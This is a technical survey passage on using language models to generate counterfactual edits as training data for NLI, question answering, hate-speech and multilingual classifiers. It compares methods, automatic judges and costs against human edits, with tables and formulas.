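The teacher had trained on MNLI, so its filtering of the edits could pass some of what it learned there to the student. Part of the student's out-of-domain gain on MNLI-hard may therefore come from this indirect exposure rather than from the contrast between originals and edits. A comparison with ordinary SNLI pairs filtered by the same teacher would help separate the two effects.

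### Editing the premise under a fixed hypothesis

By 2025, a general-purpose language model could also do the teacher's job. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, published in December 2025, Román Jaimes used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to write the edits and two models to judge them. His method also starts from a list of the shortcuts it should remove.

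To find them, he scores each pair of adjacent words $w$ in the SNLI hypotheses by how strongly it goes with a label $l$:

$$\text{score}(w,l) = \log\bigl(\mathrm{count}(w,l)\bigr) \cdot \log\frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}$$

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. Since about a third of all pairs are contradictions, its score is about 7.5 × 1.1 = 8.2. "In the" occurs about 13,900 times in contradictions, but that is only 42% of its occurrences, so it scores 2.2. The standard version of the measure uses the count instead of its logarithm, and ranks "in the" first because the phrase is so common.

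The program samples SNLI examples that contain the top 20 word pairs and has GPT-5 mini rewrite their premises. The model is instructed to make as few changes as possible, for example to the subject, action or setting, and not to change the hypothesis. Entailments become contradictions and vice versa, while half of the neutral examples become entailments and the other half contradictions. One edit puts two boys who are jumping on a trampoline "inside", which contradicts the hypothesis "The boys are outside."

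Because the hypothesis stays fixed, "nobody is" appears equally often with its old label and with a different one, and there are no rewritten hypotheses that could introduce new artifacts.

GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then check whether each edit is small, natural and correctly labeled, and the program discards any edit that either model rejects. One of these judges is also the model that wrote the edit. The judges must treat anything the premise doesn't mention as absent from the scene, which makes some labels doubtful. For example, if a premise says that a girl is posing for a picture, most people would call "The girl is posing with her dog" neutral, but under this rule it is a contradiction. Román Jaimes checked examples from the validation set by hand but doesn't report the judges' acceptance rate or an error rate.

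The finished training set has 14,631 edits and their 14,631 originals. Training only on these made the classifier worse on ordinary SNLI pairs, so he added 29,262 random SNLI pairs, drawing a new sample for each of three passes through the data. The classifier was ELECTRA-Small, a small model related to BERT. The table gives results in percent, with consistency measured on 468 pairs that the same program made.

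| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on edited pairs and their originals | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then originals and edits | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then originals, edits and fresh SNLI samples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Balanced sampling recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. Román Jaimes attributes the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The mix of labels is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. No edit aims for the label "neutral", so neutral examples make up a sixth of the edited set but a third of SNLI. A classifier trained only on the edited set would learn to predict "neutral" too rarely, and adding ordinary pairs corrects this.

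He also takes the gap between 81.6% accuracy and 63.5% consistency as evidence that the first classifier was often right for the wrong reasons, but Johnson and Marasović's approach suggests otherwise. If correct answers were scattered at random, an accuracy of 81.6% would give a consistency of about 67%, and 90.3% would give about 82%. Both measured consistencies are close to these figures, so the rise in consistency adds little to what the rise in accuracy already shows. All the tests used SNLI captions, so it is unclear whether the classifier improved on other kinds of text.

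### Question answering and distillation

In question answering, a filter can check whether a model finds the intended answer in the edited passage. *CATfOOD* used a language model to write new questions and answers for retrieved passages, then trained smaller models on the results. This was meant to improve the smaller models' accuracy on data from other domains and their calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

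*COFFEQA*, from October 2026, uses edited passages for distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the output of a larger teacher. Its student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each word of the answer, whereas DISCO's teacher only selects training examples. The researchers wanted the method to work with as few as 16 examples.

Editing a passage to support a new answer has no effect if the teacher ignores the passage and answers from memory. One teacher, the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, answered 73.5% of ordinary TriviaQA questions exactly right but only 31.5% after the passages had new answers. The filter therefore computes a score for each edit:

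$$\mathrm{CFD} = \frac{L(A' \mid Q, C')\ /\ L(A' \mid Q)}{F_1 + \delta}$$

$Q$ is the question, $C'$ the edited passage and $A'$ the new answer. The loss $L$ is low when the teacher assigns an answer a high probability, $F_1$ measures the overlap between the teacher's answer and $A'$, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the edited passage reduces the loss from 4.0 to 0.4 and the teacher's answer matches $A'$ exactly. The score is then 0.1, below the limit of 0.3, so the program keeps the edit. If $F_1$ were only 0.25, the score would be 0.4 and the program would discard the edit.

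The researchers compared their method with the baseline at equal budgets. For a budget of 32, the baseline used 32 original examples, while their method used 16 originals and 16 edits. Averaged over five datasets and five budgets, the method raised the F1 score of T5 students from 66.4 to 69.3 and that of Qwen2.5 students from 66.2 to 67.7. On three outside datasets, the gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

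This comparison overstates the benefit of the edits, because both methods start with the examples on which the teacher is least certain, and such examples make poor training data. The baseline's accuracy fell as its budget grew. The table gives a more informative comparison, between T5 students trained on nearly the same originals with and without edits. It shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

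| Number of originals | Originals only | Originals and an equal number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| 32 | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| 64 | 54.8 | 59.7 |
| 128 | 56.1 | 59.5 |

The edits help by 2 to 5 points, but choosing better originals may help more. In a separate experiment with 100 originals, students got 57% of answers right when the teacher was least certain about the examples and 67% when it was more certain. If the setup was otherwise the same, unedited examples that the teacher was more certain about would have beaten every result in the table.

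### Repeating the edit until the prediction flips

A filter throws failed edits away, while MACRO uses them to train the model that wrote them. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe a method called iFlip that revises them instead:

1. A language model edits the text toward a chosen label.
2. A classifier labels the result. If it predicts the chosen label, the process stops.
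3. Otherwise, the language model receives the original, the failed edit and some feedback, and tries again, up to five times.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words that most influenced the prediction, or a critique that the language model writes itself. Lists of important words were already in use before ZeroCF, a 2025 method that puts them into a prompt with no worked examples. The related FitCF framework checks the resulting edits and uses the successful ones as worked examples in a second prompt.

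Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with a single plain prompt on film reviews, SNLI and AG News, which contains news articles on four topics. iFlip used written feedback and stopped when BERT predicted the chosen label. The table gives the percentage of edits by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that changed a classifier's prediction to any other label. The last two columns show the results when RoBERTa classified the same edits.

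| Text edited | One prompt, BERT | iFlip, BERT | One prompt, RoBERTa | iFlip, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| News articles | 41.6 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 78.2 |
| SNLI premises | 40.2 | 56.6 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| SNLI hypotheses | 53.4 | 68.0 | 82.1 | 72.6 |

iFlip did better on all four when BERT was used to classify the edits. With RoBERTa, it kept a large lead only on news articles, and the single prompt did better by 10 to 14 points on SNLI. Many of the single-prompt edits that BERT classified as failures were probably valid. In such cases, iFlip would keep revising a good edit because of the classifier's error. Its edits of news articles were also less similar in meaning to the originals, at 0.53 compared with 0.71.

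Repeated attempts mattered more than the content of the feedback. When OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, tried again without feedback, 51% of its premise edits changed BERT's prediction. Written feedback raised this to 64%, but a list of randomly chosen words raised it to 67%. Random words also did better than written feedback on news articles, by 79% to 74%. With confidence as feedback, the share of film review edits that changed the prediction fell from 96% to 68% when the model kept revising edits that had already worked instead of stopping at the first success.

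Most film reviews needed no revision, while premises took two to three rounds on average. Written feedback was the slowest kind because the model had to write a critique before each new attempt. For SNLI premises, the full run took 7.6 hours with written feedback and 1.4 hours with confidence feedback.

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the edits. The table shows their accuracy in percent. For edits by OLMo 2, it shows the range across six kinds of feedback. The revised texts are the human edits from 2019.

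| Test data | Originals only | Originals and human edits | Originals and iFlip edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 77.9 | 92.7 | 87.9–93.1 |
| Revised film reviews | 50.1 | 91.3 | 71.1–90.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.0 | 89.5 | 88.0–89.3 |
| News articles | 66.9 | | 77.9–81.8 |
| SNLI, after training with edited premises | 40.9 | 42.3 | 37.4–40.4 |
| Revised premises | 33.4 | 50.9 | 27.0–33.0 |
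| SNLI, after training with edited hypotheses | 40.9 | 58.4 | 37.5–44.1 |
| Revised hypotheses | 33.9 | 57.0 | 33.8–36.9 |

For reviews, the best iFlip edits were about as useful as human ones. The experiment had no control group with additional originals, so some of the gain may come from having twice as many training texts. In NLI, iFlip's edited premises lowered accuracy with every kind of feedback, and its edited hypotheses made little difference. Human edits helped the same classifiers, especially edits to hypotheses, so there were enough examples to learn from. Wrong labels among the iFlip edits are a likely reason for their worse results.

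Failed edits are also a risk in training data for reward models. In the causal-rubrics method of 2025, the instruction to improve or worsen an answer determines which version is labeled as better, so a failed edit puts a wrong preference into the data.

### What a usable pair costs

A low price per edit means little if most edits are unusable. The relevant figure is

$$\text{cost per usable pair} = \frac{\text{generation} + \text{checking}}{\text{share kept}}$$

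where generation and checking are the costs for each edit, whether or not it survives.

The CORE prompt for NLI, together with the model's answer, comes to roughly 700 tokens. From September 2022, OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens for the version of GPT-3 that Dixit and colleagues used, so each edit would cost about 1.4 cents. Chen and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.30 for labeling ten examples. Having three people label each edit therefore costs 9 cents, before any platform fees. If 60% of the edits have the right label, as in the CORE sample, a usable pair costs

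$$\frac{1.4 + 9}{0.6} \approx 17 \text{ cents}$$

The human edits of 2019 cost about 94 cents each.

Most of the 17 cents per usable pair goes to checking, so cheaper models lower the total only slightly. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o mini in July 2024 at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same edit costs about 0.01 cents, and the cost of a usable pair falls to 15 cents.

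Because generating edits is cheap, it is worthwhile to produce many and have a teacher model filter them before people review any. If, hypothetically, one edit in ten passed the filter and people accepted 83% of those, as they did with DISCO's, each accepted edit would require generating about 12. This calculation ignores the small cost of running the teacher.

| Method | Generation per edit that people check | Human checking | Share people accept | Cost per usable pair |
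|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, 2022 price | 1.4 cents | 9 cents | 60% | 17 cents |
| Teacher filter, 2022 price | 14 cents | 9 cents | 83% | 28 cents |
| No filter, 2024 price | 0.01 cents | 9 cents | 60% | 15 cents |
| Teacher filter, 2024 price | 0.1 cents | 9 cents | 83% | 11 cents |

At the 2022 price, making ten attempts with a long prompt cost more than the filter saved on checking. Shorter prompts, such as those for GPT-3's insertion mode, would have cost less. The extra attempts cost almost nothing at the 2024 price.

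Without a human check, each edit costs well under a cent at 2024 prices, but the wrong labels stay in the data. By DISCO's figures, more than 12,000 of 75,000 filtered edits would have the wrong label. Having three people label all 75,000 would cost $6,750.

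## Machine edits compared with human edits, from 2023

Cheap machine edits save money only if a classifier trained on them performs about as well as one trained on human edits. In 2023, researchers began comparing the two directly. Machine edits came close to human ones on some tasks and fell well short on others, usually because the edited text did not have the intended label. Finding such errors at scale requires an automatic judge, and later studies found that these judges also make many errors.

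### Sexism and hate speech

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with those of three programs: Polyjuice, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5. The human edits came from two existing collections. In one, crowd workers had made sexist posts harmless, and in the other, experts had edited posts to make them hateful or harmless. ChatGPT and Flan-T5 received much the same instructions as the human editors.

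One original sentence reads "I do not like female engineering teachers." Polyjuice changed it to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still sexist. ChatGPT wrote "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers", which is no longer sexist but changes far more than necessary.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on originals and edits, using the same amount of data for each editor. Edits made up half of the hate speech training set and a quarter of the sexism one. They assumed that every machine edit had reversed the label. They then tested the classifiers on HateCheck and on posts from other sources, three for sexism and four for hate speech.

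For hate speech, human edits gave the best results on outside data, and ChatGPT's came second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. Training with either human or ChatGPT edits worked better than training with the originals alone, but edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results.

Wrong labels explain much of this ranking. Two of the researchers labeled 100 edits by each program for each task, without looking at the originals. The table gives the results for sexism, then for hate speech. Similarity is a model's estimate of how close the edit's meaning is to the original's, with a maximum of 1.

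| Editor | Edit distance in words | Similarity | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 / 6.7 | 0.81 / 0.73 | |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 / 14.5 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 14% / 42% |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 0.91 / 0.86 | about 79% / 84% for these two together |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 / 1.7 | 0.90 / 0.89 | |

(The paper gives wrong-label rates for all three programs together and for ChatGPT alone. The figures for the other two follow from these.)

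With ChatGPT's edits, about 21% of the whole hate speech training set had the wrong label, compared with 3.5% of the sexism set. With the other programs' edits, about 42% of the hate speech set was mislabeled. Surprisingly, ChatGPT's edits still helped with hate speech.

ChatGPT sometimes refused to make a harmless post hateful and wrote a statement about kindness and respect instead. The researchers tried to filter out these refusals, but some entered the training data labeled as hate speech.

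They found them with a score called pointwise V-information, which measures how much a text helps a classifier predict the label assigned to it:

$$\mathrm{PVI} = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives label $y$ given text $x$, and $p(y)$ is the probability it gives without the text. If two labels are equally common, the score can't exceed 1. A negative score means the text made the assigned label less likely to the classifier, which often indicates a wrong label. For example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing". The edit was labeled non-sexist, but the classifier gave that label a probability of only about 13%, for a score of −1.91. Four of the five lowest-scoring edits labeled hateful were refusals.

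But a high score doesn't guarantee a correct label. The five highest-scoring hateful edits all came from ChatGPT and all contained the word "filthy". One called the coronavirus "a filthy disease", which is not hate speech. Sen and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's hate speech edits were too easy to learn from and the classifier learned more from the more ambiguous human edits.

The comparison also favored people because the creators of both human collections had checked the edits and removed invalid ones, while nobody checked the machine edits before training. The results therefore support a somewhat narrower claim than the one in the study's title. For sexism, ChatGPT edited 1,242 posts. If 14% of those edits were invalid, nearly 1,070 usable ones remained, compared with 648 human edits. ChatGPT's edits cost less than half a cent each, so checking them all might have been worth the money,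 but the researchers did not test this.

When ChatGPT labeled the test posts itself, with no classifier to train, it often did better than the trained classifiers, but it did much worse on a sexism dataset published after ChatGPT's launch. The older test sets may have been in its training data.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

*LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) compared several language models with human editors on sentiment and NLI. The models wrote fluent text but had trouble keeping their changes small. They did better on sentiment than on NLI, where many of their edits failed to change the label. Machine edits were also much less useful than human edits as training data, apparently because some had the wrong labels.

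A year earlier, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, had reached a similar conclusion about harder tasks. Language models did well in most cases but struggled with relation extraction, identifying how two people or things in a text are related. One reason was that the models were not very good at the task, and a model that can't reliably recognize a relation is unlikely to produce an edit that changes it.

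*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) is a benchmark that compares edits made by older tools, a language model and people. It uses the 488 film reviews that both crowd workers and experts had edited, along with SNLI pairs edited by crowd workers. The language model was Meta's Llama 2, given one worked example. The older tools were MiCE, CREST and GBDA. CREST works like MiCE, but a separately trained model chooses which words to mask. GBDA is an adversarial attack, so its edits need not change the gold label.

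The table shows the percentage of edits that changed a BERT classifier's prediction, the edit distance in words for those edits, and the average quality score, from 1 to 5, that GPT-3.5 gave the text.

| Editor | Reviews: flips | Distance | Quality | Sentence pairs: flips | Distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 70 | 73.9 | 3.14 | 39 | 6.2 | 3.63 |
| MiCE | 100 | 38.5 | 2.77 | 85 | 5.6 | 3.33 |
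| GBDA | 97 | 46.1 | 2.30 | 94 | 4.9 | 2.16 |
| CREST | 71 | 70.5 | 2.27 | 39 | 3.5 | 2.72 |
| Crowd workers | 85 | 25.0 | 2.93 | 75 | 4.1 | 3.58 |
| Experts | 81 | 29.3 | 2.96 | | | |

MiCE and GBDA had higher flip rates than the experts, but both programs had access to the BERT classifier while editing, and people did not. The experts had set out to change the gold label, so their 81% mostly reflects BERT's mistakes. BERT probably misclassified some of Llama 2's valid edits too. If it did so as often as with human edits, and never classified an invalid edit as valid, Llama 2's validity would be about 84% on reviews (70 divided by 83, the average for people) and 52% on sentence pairs (39 divided by 75). These rough estimates fit the finding that language models have more trouble with NLI.

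GPT-3.5 also gave Llama 2's text higher scores than human text on both datasets. Mistral-7B, a small open model, ranked the editors of the reviews in almost the same order. Language models may be biased toward text written by other language models. The benchmark did not test whether any of these edits improve a classifier, so its quality scores don't measure the edits' value as training data.

### How far automatic judges can be trusted

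Suppose a model judges 1,000 edits and accepts 900, but 135 of those (15%) have the wrong label. Only 765 edits, or 76.5% of the total, are usable, even though the model accepted 90%. Generating more edits can replace the rejected ones, but it doesn't correct the wrong labels that enter the training data with the accepted ones.

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested which models best judge whether an edit has changed a text's label. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited news articles, film review sentences and SNLI pairs, using two prompting methods. Fifteen models then judged the edits. For comparison, 90 native English speakers labeled 45 edits for each combination of editing model, prompting method and dataset.

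The table shows, for one of the two methods, the percentage of edits by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that each judge classified as having a new label. A distilled judge has the same architecture as the editor but was trained on the output of a third, stronger model.

| Judge | Relation to the editor | News | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 64.4 | 42.2 | 100 |
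| Llama 3 70B | same model | 62.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | same family | 66.2 | 82.8 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | distilled | 60.6 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Phi-4 | independent | 63.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 |
| Mistral Large | independent | 52.8 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| RoBERTa | independent, fine-tuned on the dataset | 43.2 | 79.0 | 62.6 |

(The paper prints only the differences from the human figures. It describes them as judge minus human, but some judges would then exceed 100%, so the subtraction must run the other way.)

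On film reviews, every model judge in the table found far more label changes than people did, so taking a vote among the models would not have corrected the error. The researchers suggest that models have trouble with incomplete edits, where the new wording supports one label and the rest of the text supports another.

These results don't support the idea that models are lenient toward their own edits. Across the five editors, two methods and three datasets, the editing model found more label changes in its own edits than Phi-4 found in only about a third of the 30 comparisons. A judge from the editor's own model family can still share its mistakes, and an independent judge may too.

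As judges, independent models that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset came closest to the human figure 2.17 times as often as they were furthest from it. For independent models that had been fine-tuned on it, the ratio was 0.54, although these were generally the most accurate on unedited text. A fine-tuned classifier has probably learned some of the dataset's shortcuts, and a good counterfactual edit makes those shortcuts fail. Even the best judges were off by 22.78 percentage points on average. Training on labels from judges that were closer to the human figures generally produced better classifiers.

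These comparisons use overall rates, which can match even when the judge and the people disagree about individual edits. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts ten edits and wrongly rejects ten others has the same acceptance rate as the people.

The human figures are doubtful too. People found a new label in 100% of the sentence pairs for all ten combinations of editor and method. This is hard to believe, since 17% of DISCO's edits had the wrong label even after a teacher model filtered them. Agreement between annotators was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Careless labeling also inflates the count, because any label other than the original's counts as a change. Someone guessing at random among four news topics would report a change 75% of the time, and the human figures for news average 74.9%. The annotators agreed too often to have been simply guessing,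 but human error may explain part of the gap between people and judges.

A language model's judgment of an edit also depends on how the question is phrased. Nguyen and colleagues gave models edits with deliberately wrong labels and found a strong tendency to agree with whatever label was shown, though GPT-4 was less prone to this. It is therefore safer to have the judge choose a label without seeing the intended one than to ask it whether the intended one is correct.

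*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a related test from September 2026. Mistral-7B wrote two replies to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a given criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers checked that the pairs differed as intended. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each reply separately. Across 493 pairs, it judged both replies correctly in 37.7% and both incorrectly in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would give 25%, 25% and 50%. The judge was small, and it graded replies instead of checking labels, but the test shows that using a judge from a different model family than the writer was not enough to make the judgments reliable. *iFlip* used three larger judges alongside a user study, but they assessed the subjective quality of edits, not their labels.

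### Models that edit until their own prediction changes

A model might not need a judge if it could predict how much it had to change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can do this when making edits to flip their own predictions. Edits for training data have a different purpose, but they can also change too little or too much.

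The researchers used short descriptions of people and houses instead of reviews. In one task, a model is given a house's floor area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it has, and predicts whether the house costs more than $1.5 million. The model then has to change these details so that it would give the opposite answer. The other tasks were predicting income from age and education, and heart disease from four facts about a patient. Each dataset had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect the model's prediction for every one and find the smallest change that would reverse its answer.

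They measured how far an edit overshot with

$$\mathrm{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

where $z$ is the original, $z'$ the model's edit and $z^*$ the nearest input with the opposite prediction. The distance $d$ is the average change across the features, each as a share of its range. If a model raises one of four features by 40% of its range, $d$ is 0.1. If a quarter of that increase would have been enough, the overshoot is 0.075.

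To check an edit, the researchers had the model classify it in a new conversation, because the model's first answer may influence the classification if both are in the same conversation. They took this precaution from Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025).

The study tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. When asked for a counterfactual, o3 changed its prediction every time on all three tasks, but it overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would work, o3 overshot by at most 0.02, but only about 40% of its edits changed the prediction.

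The other models showed the same conflict. On the income task, the average share of successful edits fell from 97% to 36% when the prompt asked for minimal changes. Averaged over all models and tasks, the models found the smallest successful edit 2.9% of the time without that request and 14.9% of the time with it. Twenty rewordings of each prompt made little difference for Llama 3.3. More capable models were not consistently better.

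Unstable predictions do not seem to explain most of the failed edits. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times and had Llama 3.3 classify its failed edits again, 91.4% of them failed under every wording.

A review has no list of possible values, so the numbers don't apply directly to reviews. But the conflict resembles Sen and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT, which rewrote much of each post, reached the new label far more often than Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, which changed a word or two. It also suggests that adding "make as few changes as possible" to a prompt can lower validity, and that the model will not detect the drop.

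### Editing in other languages

All of these comparisons used English. In their January 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested two ways of making edits in Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. The model either edited the text directly in the target language, or edited the English version and translated the result. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each used both methods, for NLI and for sentences on seven topics.

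The table gives the percentage of edits that changed multilingual BERT's prediction, averaged over the three editors. The last column gives that classifier's accuracy on unedited topic sentences.

| Language | NLI: direct | NLI: translated | Topics: direct | Topics: translated | Classifier's accuracy on topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.6 | | 89.1 | | 87.8 |
| Spanish | 44.7 | 46.2 | 78.9 | 85.0 | 86.8 |
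| German | 42.4 | 44.9 | 78.4 | 90.0 | 86.3 |
| Arabic | 39.5 | 43.7 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 37.8 |
| Hindi | 39.2 | 42.8 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 78.4 |
| Swahili | 35.5 | 43.8 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 70.1 |

Translation usually flipped more predictions, with the largest gains for Swahili in NLI and German in topic classification. The high Arabic figures for topic classification mean little because the classifier already gets most Arabic sentences wrong.

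Translated edits were less similar to the originals. For Swahili NLI pairs, the average similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.32. Much of this drop may come from the model that measures similarity, which also gave low scores to Swahili sentences paired with their exact counterparts in other languages.

The researchers found four recurring errors:

- The model returned the original unchanged. This happened with 6.7% of topic sentences and 2.1% of NLI pairs.
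- It added a negation that did not produce the new label.
- It contradicted itself, for example by stating both that an event took place and that it was forbidden.
- It answered in the wrong language, usually English. This happened mostly with Arabic and Swahili.

They then trained multilingual BERT on texts in all six languages, with and without the directly written edits. The model that wrote each edit also supplied its label. The table shows accuracy without edits and the average change from adding them.

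| Language | NLI without edits | Change | Topics without edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | +2.0 | 82.8 | +2.7 |
| Spanish | 68.7 | +2.0 | 87.9 | +1.3 |
| German | 67.6 | +0.9 | 87.9 | −1.3 |
| Arabic | 63.2 | +1.7 | 54.6 | −1.3 |
| Hindi | 62.0 | −0.1 | 80.8 | −1.0 |
| Swahili | 59.0 | −2.8 | 78.8 | −5.1 |

The topic scores move in steps of about one point, which implies a test set of 99 sentences, so most of those changes amount to one or two sentences. The steady loss for Swahili is more convincing, since it appeared with all three editors on both tasks. Augmentation in all six languages works much better than augmentation in English alone, as the paper emphasizes, but most of that advantage does not come from the edits. For Arabic topic sentences, training on the unedited originals in all six languages already raised accuracy from 25.3% to 54.6%.

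Translated edits changed more predictions than directly written ones but were worse for training. On NLI, adding directly written edits raised accuracy in 14 of 18 combinations of language and editor, while adding translated edits lowered it in 14 of 18.

Removing unchanged copies and texts in the wrong language improved the results by 0.2 to 1.2 points in English, Arabic, German and Spanish. The paper reports gains of more than two points for Hindi and Swahili, but these are uncertain because the starting scores it gives for those languages match its topic results, not its NLI results.

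The researchers also tested the classifiers on human edits. When all the training data was in English, adding English machine edits raised accuracy on human-edited English topic sentences from 68% to between 82% and 86%. With training data in all six languages, the gain was only 2 to 6 points. On human-edited NLI pairs, nearly all the classifiers scored below 50% with or without machine edits, and in English the machine edits usually lowered the score.

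### Where people still do better

The evidence favoring human editors is strongest in NLI, where a small change has to produce an exact relation between two sentences. Machine edits did worse than human ones on this task in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, and iFlip's edited premises lowered accuracy, while human edits raised it. People also did better on hate speech, and they generally changed the label with smaller edits than ChatGPT or Llama 2. On film reviews, the best machine edits were about as useful for training as human ones. For sexism detection, adding machine edits to human ones worked better than human edits alone.

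Many of the models in these comparisons, including Polyjuice, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the small Flan-T5, are now obsolete. The 2025 and 2026 studies use more recent models, but none is close to the best available in late 2026. None of these studies compares a 2026 model's edits with human edits as training data, so the claim that people make better edits applies to models from 2022 to 2025.

Better models will probably make fewer labeling errors, and refusals and answers in the wrong language should be fairly easy to fix or filter out. The conflict between keeping edits small and making them valid may last longer, since it affected o3 as much as weaker models. As models improve, the few remaining bad edits are likely to be borderline cases, which both automatic judges and human annotators evaluate least reliably.
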